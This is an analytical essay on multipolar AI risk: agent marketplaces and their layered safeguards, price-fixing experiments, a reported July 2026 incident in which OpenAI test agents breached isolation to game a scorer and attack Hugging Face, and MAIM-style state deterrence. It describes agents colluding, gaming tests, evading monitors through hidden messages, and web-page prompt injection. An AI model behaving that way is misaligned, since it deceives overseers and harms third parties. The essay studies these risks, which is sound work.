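Cost also favours specialists, because the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per task and always succeeds, while a specialist costs 10 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. If failures are easy to spot, a buyer who tries the specialist first pays 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = $0.20 on average. The saving disappears if checking the specialist's work costs more than 80 cents.

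Three months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had described how trade could extend this division of labour. If an agent answers a question with help from a second, which relied on a third, payment should pass down the chain according to what each contributed. Agents would then earn most by concentrating on what they do best.

Companies already organise people like this, but AI agents have some advantages. They can exchange information very quickly, many of them may be copies of one model, and a coordinator can deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of managers. Shared technical standards make it easier to connect agents to tools and to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the network could stay sparse while agents are hard to connect, and then grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

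### Why tests of single agents would miss it

If tested individually, A, B, C and D would all fail to produce a financial report. Testing every possible team is impractical, since a hundred agents can form about 3.9 million different teams of four. A new coordinator that was much better at splitting up tasks could also suddenly let the same agents do far more as a group. The specialists themselves would not have changed, so their developers would have no new model to test.

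A network of agents could hire people for narrow or physical jobs that require skills it lacks, while setting the objectives itself. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that most safety evaluations still analyse models in isolation. The same publication announced a funding call of up to $10 million, which Tomašev and colleagues' paper helped inspire. Tomašev and colleagues would instead look for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks none of their members can solve alone. They would also map which agents work together, to detect stable clusters that may be turning into an "intelligence core". They don't show that this mapping would work, and a cluster of agents that often work together might only be doing a routine job such as payroll.

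### A market with a fence around it

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be planned or grow by accident, and it is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and very permeable one unless somebody intervenes. A crash among trading agents could then spread to the human economy.

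They suggest that a separate currency for agents might partly contain such a crash. The currency could also make the market fairer. In early studies, people with more capable agents got better deals. To reduce this advantage, designers could give every user the same budget and auction off shared resources such as computing power. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed testing such auctions by whether anyone would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would only partly solve the problem, because a more capable agent would also bid more cleverly.

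*Distributional AGI Safety* turns this kind of market into a safety system with four layers.

| Layer | What it is for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Setting the rules of trade | Controlled links to the outside world, verified identities, reputations, deposits, automatic halts |
| **Baseline agent safety** | Deciding which agents may enter | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
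| **Monitoring and oversight** | Catching what the rules miss | Real-time tracking of risks, staged attacks to find weaknesses, human overseers who can intervene |
| **Regulation** | Bringing in outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Aligning each agent is therefore still necessary, but it is only part of one layer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe transactions between agents more easily than a single system's thinking. This advantage would shrink if agents learned to hide messages in ordinary text, as GPT-4 sometimes could.

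### One report's path through the market

Suppose a pension fund asks agent A for a report on a mining company and plans to trade on it. Before A can enter the market, its owner has to register a legal identity, and A has to pass the safety tests. A then receives an unforgeable identifier that links everything A does to its owner. A's registered role determines which data and tools it may use.

Agent A needs another agent to read the company's filings, and Agent C offers digital certificates of its past work. These are useful only if A trusts whoever signed them. The market also has to stop owners from creating large numbers of fake customers to vouch for their agents. It can also require C to deposit a bond, which C loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

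The bond needed to deter cheating depends on how often the market catches cheats. Suppose C can gain $50 by making up the figures, but loses both the $50 and the bond if caught. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the bond must be above $450 to deter C. If the chance is one in two, a bond above $50 is enough. Weak detection therefore requires large bonds, which small honest sellers may be unable to afford.

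B searches for news through a controlled gateway rather than the open web. If someone hides instructions in a web page telling any AI that reads it to recommend the mining company's shares, the market's filters should remove them before they reach B. D runs its code in its own sealed environment. If D suddenly starts creating new agents or its transactions surge, a circuit breaker slows or stops it.

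In the earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues divide the response to such an alarm into three tiers. Automated overseers flag the problem, a second automated system can freeze the account while it gathers evidence, and human experts decide only the hardest or most serious cases.

When A delivers the report, an automatic contract pays A if an AI judge finds that the work meets the agreed terms. A person approves the fund's trade before any money leaves the market. If the fund loses money because C misread a number, investigators can trace the mistake through a log that nobody can alter. The law might hold the whole group liable, as it does a company, and an insurer might cover the loss and charge C more in future.

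Several of these steps depend on something an AI could attack or overwhelm. The AI judge needs protection from manipulation, and people can't carefully approve thousands of trades an hour. Agents may also learn to stay just below the threshold that trips a circuit breaker, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret and change them.

### What the layers have in common

The proposal relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer independently stops 90% of harmful actions, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But the log, the reputations, the bonds and legal liability all depend on knowing who owns each agent. If 1% of harmful agents could get past every layer by using false identities, about one harmful action in 100 would get through instead of one in 10,000.

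Control over the registry and the power to freeze accounts would also be valuable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take over these central systems and disable them or use them as weapons.

The market also has to attract agents. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, but buyers will pay extra only if they would suffer from an accident themselves. The fence has a similar problem. As the earlier paper notes, no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is, and a firm that keeps its agents inside while its rivals trade freely outside may lose business. The firm's choice resembles that of the two laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma, and it would arise even if every agent were aligned with its owner.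 Regulators could require everyone to use the market, but the other layers would then depend on regulation, the outermost layer.

### Would one strong model do the job instead?

To support their hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single model has all the skills of a person, and that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. The three-hour figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and it quickly became outdated. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. As single models become more general, there are fewer missing skills for a team of models to supply.

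Experiments also give little support to the idea that a team of agents generally reasons better than one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on questions that require combining several facts, allowing both the same amount of reasoning. Across three model families and five ways of organising a team, the single agent did as well or better unless something impaired its ability to use the material it was given.

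*PACE* (2026) collected published comparisons of agent teams with single agents. Teams beat one attempt by a single agent in 37% of 358 comparisons, though one study supplied half of these. When the single agent could make several attempts, teams won only 24% of 360 comparisons. Teams did better on financial research that splits into parallel parts, like the report above, and worse on software and planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

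*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that in customer service under a written policy, a single agent did better than a team of agents at every level of ability tested, and was much cheaper. But the team had a serious handicap. Its planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent used, and when the planner ordered a change to records, that agent carried out the order as given only 25% of the time.

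The best evidence for teams of agents comes from very long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that split a million-step task into single steps and completed it without an error, which no single agent comes close to doing. The chance of a mistake at each step depends partly on how much material the model has to keep track of. If splitting a 1,000-step task raises reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 37% to 90%. This gain in reliability has to outweigh whatever the agents lose when they hand work to each other.

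Most of these experiments test whether dividing up the thinking helps, so they are less relevant to agents that have different data, tools or permissions. Even a very clever model can't read a private database that the model's owner has no right to use, so it may have to buy the answer from an agent with access. Progress in general models therefore weakens the argument from missing skills much more than the arguments from cost and access.

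The most likely network is probably one in which a few strong general models give work to cheaper or better-connected agents. Tests of the strongest model would then reveal much, but not all, of what the network could do. Such a network may also have a single owner. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most present-day cases involve teams run by a single actor. Tomašev and colleagues also intend their safeguards for networks of full AGIs, so the proposal could be useful even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong.

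### Do markets discipline agents or help them collude?

Agents can fix prices in a market that is meant to reward them for good work at low prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

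How well competition works depends on who is competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports experiments with sellers based on the model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers were patient unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike | 22% |
| Two, one of them impatient | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
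| Two, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

A market with many varied sellers would therefore discipline them better than one with two or three, though the change from two sellers to three shows that the pattern isn't simple. The data result also poses a problem for the proposal, because sellers who could read a complete log of transactions would see at once when a rival had cut its price. The log would help overseers, but it would be safer if only they could read it.

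Agents can charge high prices without colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheats. They tested for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a seller enforcing the cartel should respond by cutting its own price more than it would just to protect its current profit. Of nine language-model agents given instructions but no special training, only one punished the price cut. Most of the others that reached high prices did so by following crude rules that didn't respond to the market.

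The remedy depends on whether anyone enforces the high price. If nobody does, a new seller can undercut it and keep the customers, but a cartel that punishes cheating requires a stronger remedy. Training can also produce enforcement by accident. When Tran and Yu trained small models against a rival that cheated, copies of the resulting agent enforced high prices against each other in four of nine training runs, though only weakly.

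In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Google DeepMind's proposal. Pairs of AI-run firms chose how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the goods between them. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce it. A system that monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules cut severe collusion to 5.6%, or about five runs.

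This is encouraging evidence that penalties work better than a written ban. However, each market had only two firms, and the penalties were based on the same kind of market data that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid the visible signs of collusion. The published rules would make that easier, which is one reason to keep some thresholds secret.

Existing law may not deal with the problem. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law often tolerates people who keep prices high without an agreement because such coordination is difficult and tends to break down. If AI agents can do it reliably, that reason no longer holds.

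### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

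OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. Over about five days, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

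These figures are approximate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' communication was also missing from their data.

The group achieved things that no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. This strongly supports the claim that tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, and it shows that agents can work together in large numbers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) had found that the burden of communication grows faster than the number of agents, but its tests used at most nine agents.

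The attack is weaker evidence for the rest of the patchwork hypothesis. The agents pooled their efforts on a common problem rather than buying and selling specialised services, and breaking into a company requires far less than the full range of human abilities.

The incident does show how easily the proposed safeguards could fail. The agents' isolation was stricter than the barrier proposed for the market, and it still failed. OpenAI owned every agent, so no ownership record was missing, but its technical report on the incident says it didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A circuit breaker might have stopped the agents early, because any message between isolated agents is suspicious. But in a busy market, where agents are meant to exchange messages all day, overseers would have to pick out the harmful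 messages.

The attack was collusion by misaligned agents. It would not have happened if every agent had done what OpenAI wanted, so making each agent more reliable would have helped directly. In price-fixing, by contrast, the agents serve their owners and harm someone else.

All the agents in the incident belonged to OpenAI, so it shows that many agents can coordinate but is not evidence about whether rival powers would balance one another. Agents working for rival companies would have less reason to take risks for one another, and in a market they could lose their bonds and reputations for doing so. They might still cooperate against a common obstacle, such as the market's overseers, especially if their owners all rented the same model.

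## One AGI project or several: deterrence, central control and shared power

How many powers end up with advanced AI depends partly on what governments do. A government can merge its country's AI companies into one project or leave them to compete. It can agree on limits with rival states, or threaten to attack a rival that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is the best-known case for making that threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their overall "Multipolar Strategy" combines this threat with measures to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and to keep the United States competitive.

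### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Their argument starts with a state that alone controls a superintelligence. Its AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Either way, rivals have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

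If every state expects this, none should try to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return.

States would still have a reason to attack even if alignment improved. If AI systems always obeyed their owners, states could stop worrying that a rival would lose control of one. But they would have more reason to fear domination, because a conqueror would want an obedient superintelligence.

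The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state might begin by spying on its rival's laboratories and secretly spoiling training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres with cyberweapons, then with missiles or drones, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether stronger ones are necessary.

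In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they think states could carry out such threats. The leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself better, but that would take time and money it needs to keep up with competitors.

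They also say that, to make the standoff more stable, states should tell each other how they would escalate and which AI projects they would find intolerable. States should also set up ways to verify what happens in each other's data centres, and avoid protecting their own so heavily that a rival panics. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The original paper also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians.

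Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will prevent a reckless race for some years, until states can move to agreements they can verify.

### Can a state see its rival's progress?

Better algorithms are much harder to detect than data centres, which satellites can find, or chip shipments, which customs records can reveal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. R1 cost much less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

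Spies would have to watch many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites. A state could release false information to make its progress look slower than it is. Spying could also increase tension, because the same agents who monitor a rival's AI can steal it.

Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real attempts at domination are rare. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is such an attempt, and that spies raise the alarm for 80% of these and for 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly report 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly report 95 harmless ones. About 70% of the alarms would be false, and acting on every alarm would mean attacking more than two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

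Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals would reduce it. They are right that states would spy on and fear each other without MAIM. But they also expect states to become more accepting of sabotage as the stakes become clearer to them. That acceptance would make states more likely to attack on the same evidence, so some of the danger comes from MAIM itself.

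MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out a circular argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. But to credibly threaten an attack if its rival crosses the line, the state must already be able to see whether the rival has crossed it, which is what the inspections are meant to show. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival lets inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist it.

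### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without any human involvement. They think this is the most plausible way for a state to get far ahead quickly, even if a second state starts only months behind.

MIRI objects that this line is very close to the disaster it is supposed to prevent. An AI that can write software by itself may need little change before it can do research by itself. AI's share of research also tends to grow gradually, so a state could automate a little more each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to attack. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of such research, is difficult because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and may find ways to improve it after training.

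Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. If it took days or weeks, the leader might finish before its rivals noticed.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would know if the grid went down, and only the American response would be uncertain. With AI research, states could also disagree about whether anything had happened.

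MIRI would prefer a line based on the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence. But the world would have to wait longer for other benefits of advanced AI.

### Would the threat be credible?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state might be too afraid of retaliation to attack. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination of the world than nuclear war.

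Whether a state would sabotage a rival's AGI project depends on how much the attack would reduce the chance of domination by that rival. Suppose the state considers domination a loss of 100 and nuclear war a loss of 300, and thinks an attack has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The attack then adds an expected loss of 30. If it reduced the chance of domination from 40% to 20%, it would prevent an expected loss of only 20, so the state should hold back. If it reduced the chance to 5%, it would prevent an expected loss of 35 and be worth the risk. A threat of ineffective sabotage is therefore hard to believe, even from a state that badly wants to stop its rival.

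There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, rebuild a data centre or train their model elsewhere. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If a project needs 12 months of work and an attack destroys two months' worth every six months, the project will still finish in month 16. To halt it, attacks would have to destroy work as fast as developers do it.

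A MIRI author reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down. He had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited.

The threat of sabotage may be a poor deterrent even if the sabotage would succeed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so the state might as well try. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something beyond the programme, but threats against targets unrelated to AI would also make a wider war more likely.

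Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Repeated sabotage shows the state that its rival is serious and makes the state divert money from research to defence. The state may also choose a less alarming way of developing AI. If it keeps going and refuses all negotiation, everyone knows what it intends. They add that the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleads critics, because MAIM depends on acting first rather than on surviving an attack and striking back.

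I think that difference is the most serious problem with the proposal. A nuclear power that receives a doubtful warning can wait, because enough of its missiles would survive to retaliate. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence may not be able to wait, since a finished system could prevent any later sabotage. Both sides therefore have a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. MAIM's supporters can say that this temptation exists anyway and that they are trying to control it. But the necessary inspections and agreed rules take years to negotiate, and states could easily adopt the threats first.

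### Surviving a rival's success

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote that critique, works at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he describes his alternative. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other in research, and learn as much as possible about each other's progress. Above all, they would make themselves harder to harm by protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity, and hiding, dispersing or hardening their AI infrastructure.

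Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prioritize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, so it doesn't involve winning the race or slowing it.

Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM give opposite advice about data centres mainly because they expect different kinds of progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. An AI might be brilliant at programming years before it transforms biology, and factories would still have to make whatever it designed. No single breakthrough would then allow one state to disarm another, and a protected data centre would be reassuring because its owner would have less to fear. If progress instead came in one leap, an invulnerable data centre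 would look like preparation for world domination.

Parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict with each other. If both countries hide and disperse their AI infrastructure, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. They could reduce this problem by protecting data centres with defences that don't hide them, such as strong walls.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a third option, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. This would keep a decisive American victory possible. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines. Other countries would find it hard to distinguish from the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

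### One project or several within a country

States also have to decide how many projects to allow at home. Supporters of centralisation sometimes propose a national AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose trying to win a monopoly this way because they believe China would respond.

If America and China each merged their AI companies, there would still be two projects, possibly in a stable balance. A single American project with no close rival could instead lead to a unipolar outcome.

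*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, 2025) describes eight possible worlds that differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI and in who gains from it.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States gains** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
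| **Its rivals gain** | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| **Both lose power** | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| **Development stops** | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The New '90s", America leads and the others trail behind, much as they did after the Soviet Union collapsed. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development, according to geopolitic.ro (2025).

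Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome. Their scenarios alone can't show this, because the same four results appear in both columns. The scenarios are more useful as a warning that neither choice guarantees a particular winner. They were tested and revised through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and were chosen for how much they would change the world, even if they were unlikely. Pavel and colleagues also judge success largely by what happens to the United States, so a Brazilian or Indian government might produce a very different table.

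*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, finds that centralising Western AGI development could either increase or reduce racing, and could either strengthen or weaken security. It tentatively opposes centralisation because a single project would concentrate power.

Merging the leading American companies would end the race between them. On the figures discussed earlier, they are only weeks apart, while Chinese models trail by about seven months. A merged project could therefore spend several months on safety tests and still be ahead. But if the Chinese government saw the merger as a bid for dominance, it might invest more, steal more or attack, and the commercial race could give way to a more dangerous military one.

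A single project would have fewer buildings and employees to guard, and could get more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year. If these chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one model is stolen. One project would be safer as long as its own chance of theft was below 41%, which seems achievable even if spies tried much harder.

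Theft, however, could help keep power balanced. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might keep up with America by stealing its models, even if Chinese companies could not develop equally good ones. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM counts theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Better security protects the public from criminals and terrorists, but it also helps a leader keep its lead.

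The danger of misuse depends less on how many projects there are than on who can use what they produce. Five companies that screen their customers could be safer than one that lets anybody download its model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a multipolar world in which several great powers have advanced AI, but with tight control below the state level so that terrorists can't get AI systems skilled at hacking or virology.

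Some people who favour many AI systems want power to be shared much more widely. They hope that open models would let far more people search for flaws, and that personal AI agents could help people make agreements without a central authority. Systems of unrelated design could also check each other's work with less risk of collusion. These are real advantages, but if a single person with an AI could engineer a pandemic, wide access would require defences that protect against even the worst user.

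The risk of concentrating power is the strongest reason to keep several projects. Whoever controlled a single project would control the most capable AI in the country, and an obedient system could help them escape the limits that elections and courts impose. If several companies had similar systems, one could expose or resist another's attempt to seize power. Having several companies would offer less protection against a government that could take over all of them at once. A country might also need laws that limit what its leaders can order an AI to do, however many projects it has.

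Centralisation would make a rival's threats under MAIM more credible, because the rival would have fewer laboratories to watch and fewer sites to attack. It would also give the rival more reason to carry them out.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Several of these questions come up in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

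Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which the facilitators summarise as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Theft may be one reason, since teams stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game, which would help those behind to catch up. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it.

However, these multipolar games often weren't peaceful. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, so a commercial race became a contest between two national blocs. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This supports the claim behind MAIM that states won't accept defeat quietly, but it suggests that the prospect of an attack doesn't reliably stop the leader from racing.

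Companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, either by nationalising companies or by partnering with them. Even teams that had agreed to slow down found it difficult to trust each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

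The facilitators became more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could keep governing themselves. They came to think that such guarantees, for democracies and non-democracies alike, were critical to success. A country has much less to fear from losing the race if the winner can't change how it is governed.

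This evidence has clear limits. The findings come from what three people remembered in structured interviews, and "often" could mean that several teams arrived together in 15 games or in 40. The rules also determine how quickly AI improves and how easily teams can catch up, so the frequency of ties reflects the rules as well as the players. Almost 200 hours of play over 43 games is about four and a half hours per game, while real leaders would have much longer to think and much more to lose. American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and would presumably have found it even harder to play a Chinese leader.

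A game can still show that an agreement has a loophole, or that a threat doesn't frighten anyone, before a government relies on it, but it can't show how likely a multipolar outcome is. Other evidence is also scarce. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the American security think tank CNAS, found that AGI's effect on competition between America and China had still received comparatively little rigorous study.

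### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. One company cannot take the other two steps alone.

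An agreement among American companies to slow down could do some good even without China. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the American leaders could delay their next models by three months and stay ahead. They couldn't do this every year unless their rivals slowed down too. A long slowdown would therefore need the agreement of every company or state close enough to overtake the others.

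Later that month, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help prevent a war by mistake. For example, if an AI agent broke out of an American test and attacked a Chinese company, the American government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But talking doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating.

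Shared danger could make an agreement easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game and finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. Each of the two laboratories gains 1 by rushing, whatever the other does. Suppose each laboratory that rushes also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, and that this added risk lowers each one's payoff by *r* on average. A laboratory that rushes then gains 1 but loses *r*, so if *r* is greater than 1, both do better to test carefully, even without a treaty.

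This would work only if states believed in the risk. If Chinese leaders think *r* is 2 and American leaders think it is 0.5, only the Chinese have a reason to hold back. Research that led both governments to the same estimate could therefore help cooperation as much as better inspections. It would help less if each government most feared the other's success. They would then also need guarantees like those the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* came to favour, so that neither had to win the race to keep its independence.

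## What the scenarios share, and whether they deserve priority over single-actor takeoff

The seven cases differ in who acts, what goes wrong and how good the evidence is.

| Case | Who acts | What goes wrong | Would it happen if every system were aligned with its principal? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead, attack and defence** | Two AI systems that seek power | The first disables the second, or both survive as rivals | Only if an owner ordered the attack | A mathematical model with invented inputs |
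| **Economy of copied minds** | Employers and brain emulations | Wages fall towards the cost of hardware | Yes | Standard economics applied to a technology nobody has built |
| **Firms run by AI** | Companies, and the states that compete to attract them | People lose influence and perhaps die out | Loss of influence: probably, for most people. Extinction: probably not | Stories, history and simple models |
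| **Bargaining failure** | AI systems acting for rival principals | They fight, or carry out threats that hurt everyone | Yes | Game theory and experiments on small agents |
| **Catalogue of multi-agent failures** | Groups of AI agents | They get in each other's way, ruin shared resources or collude | Often | Tests on language models and a few real markets |
| **Patchwork AGI** | Many specialised agents | A group gains dangerous abilities that nobody tested for | Sometimes, for example through price-fixing | Mixed results from agent teams, and one real attack |
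| **Mutual sabotage** | Rival states | A race or an act of sabotage leads to war | Yes, and states might fear domination more | Nuclear history and tabletop games |

### Shared costs, and a disagreement about deals

In most of these cases, somebody gains from an action whose harm falls mainly on others. Economists call such harm an externality. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch gave the example of a driver who gets to work on time while the car's exhaust harms everybody slightly. He thinks humanity is most likely to die out through externalities between AI systems with different designers or owners.

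An invented example shows why obedient systems don't solve this. Each of 1,000 firms can adopt a practice that earns it 10 and causes 50 in damage, split equally among all the firms. A firm that adopts the practice gains 10 and loses only 0.05 from the damage it causes, so an AI loyal to the firm will recommend it. If all 1,000 firms adopt it, each earns 10 and loses 50.

The law is also bad at dealing with harm that several parties cause together. Critch points out that a harm is easier to punish when one party is clearly responsible. His example is a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The doctor, the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient could each have prevented the bill, and none of them wanted it, but preventing it was nobody's job in particular.

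The scenarios differ in how well AI systems make deals. In the model of attack and defence, and in the accounts of bargaining failure and sabotage, disaster happens because the parties can't reach or keep an agreement. In price-fixing and the fast version of the production web, AI systems reach agreements easily and leave people out. Both could happen at once, since two shops can fix prices while their governments drift into war. But research that makes AI systems better at reaching and keeping agreements would help with the first problem and might worsen the second.

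The answers about alignment depend on what "aligned" means for a group of AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that a group might count as aligned when each system serves its own stakeholders, or only when their combined effect is good. The table uses the first meaning. Under the second, an aligned group could not, by definition, cause any of these disasters, but nobody knows how to build one. People also disagree about which combined effects are good. In Critch's example, some would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for doubling their lifespan, and others would not.

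### Are many powers likely?

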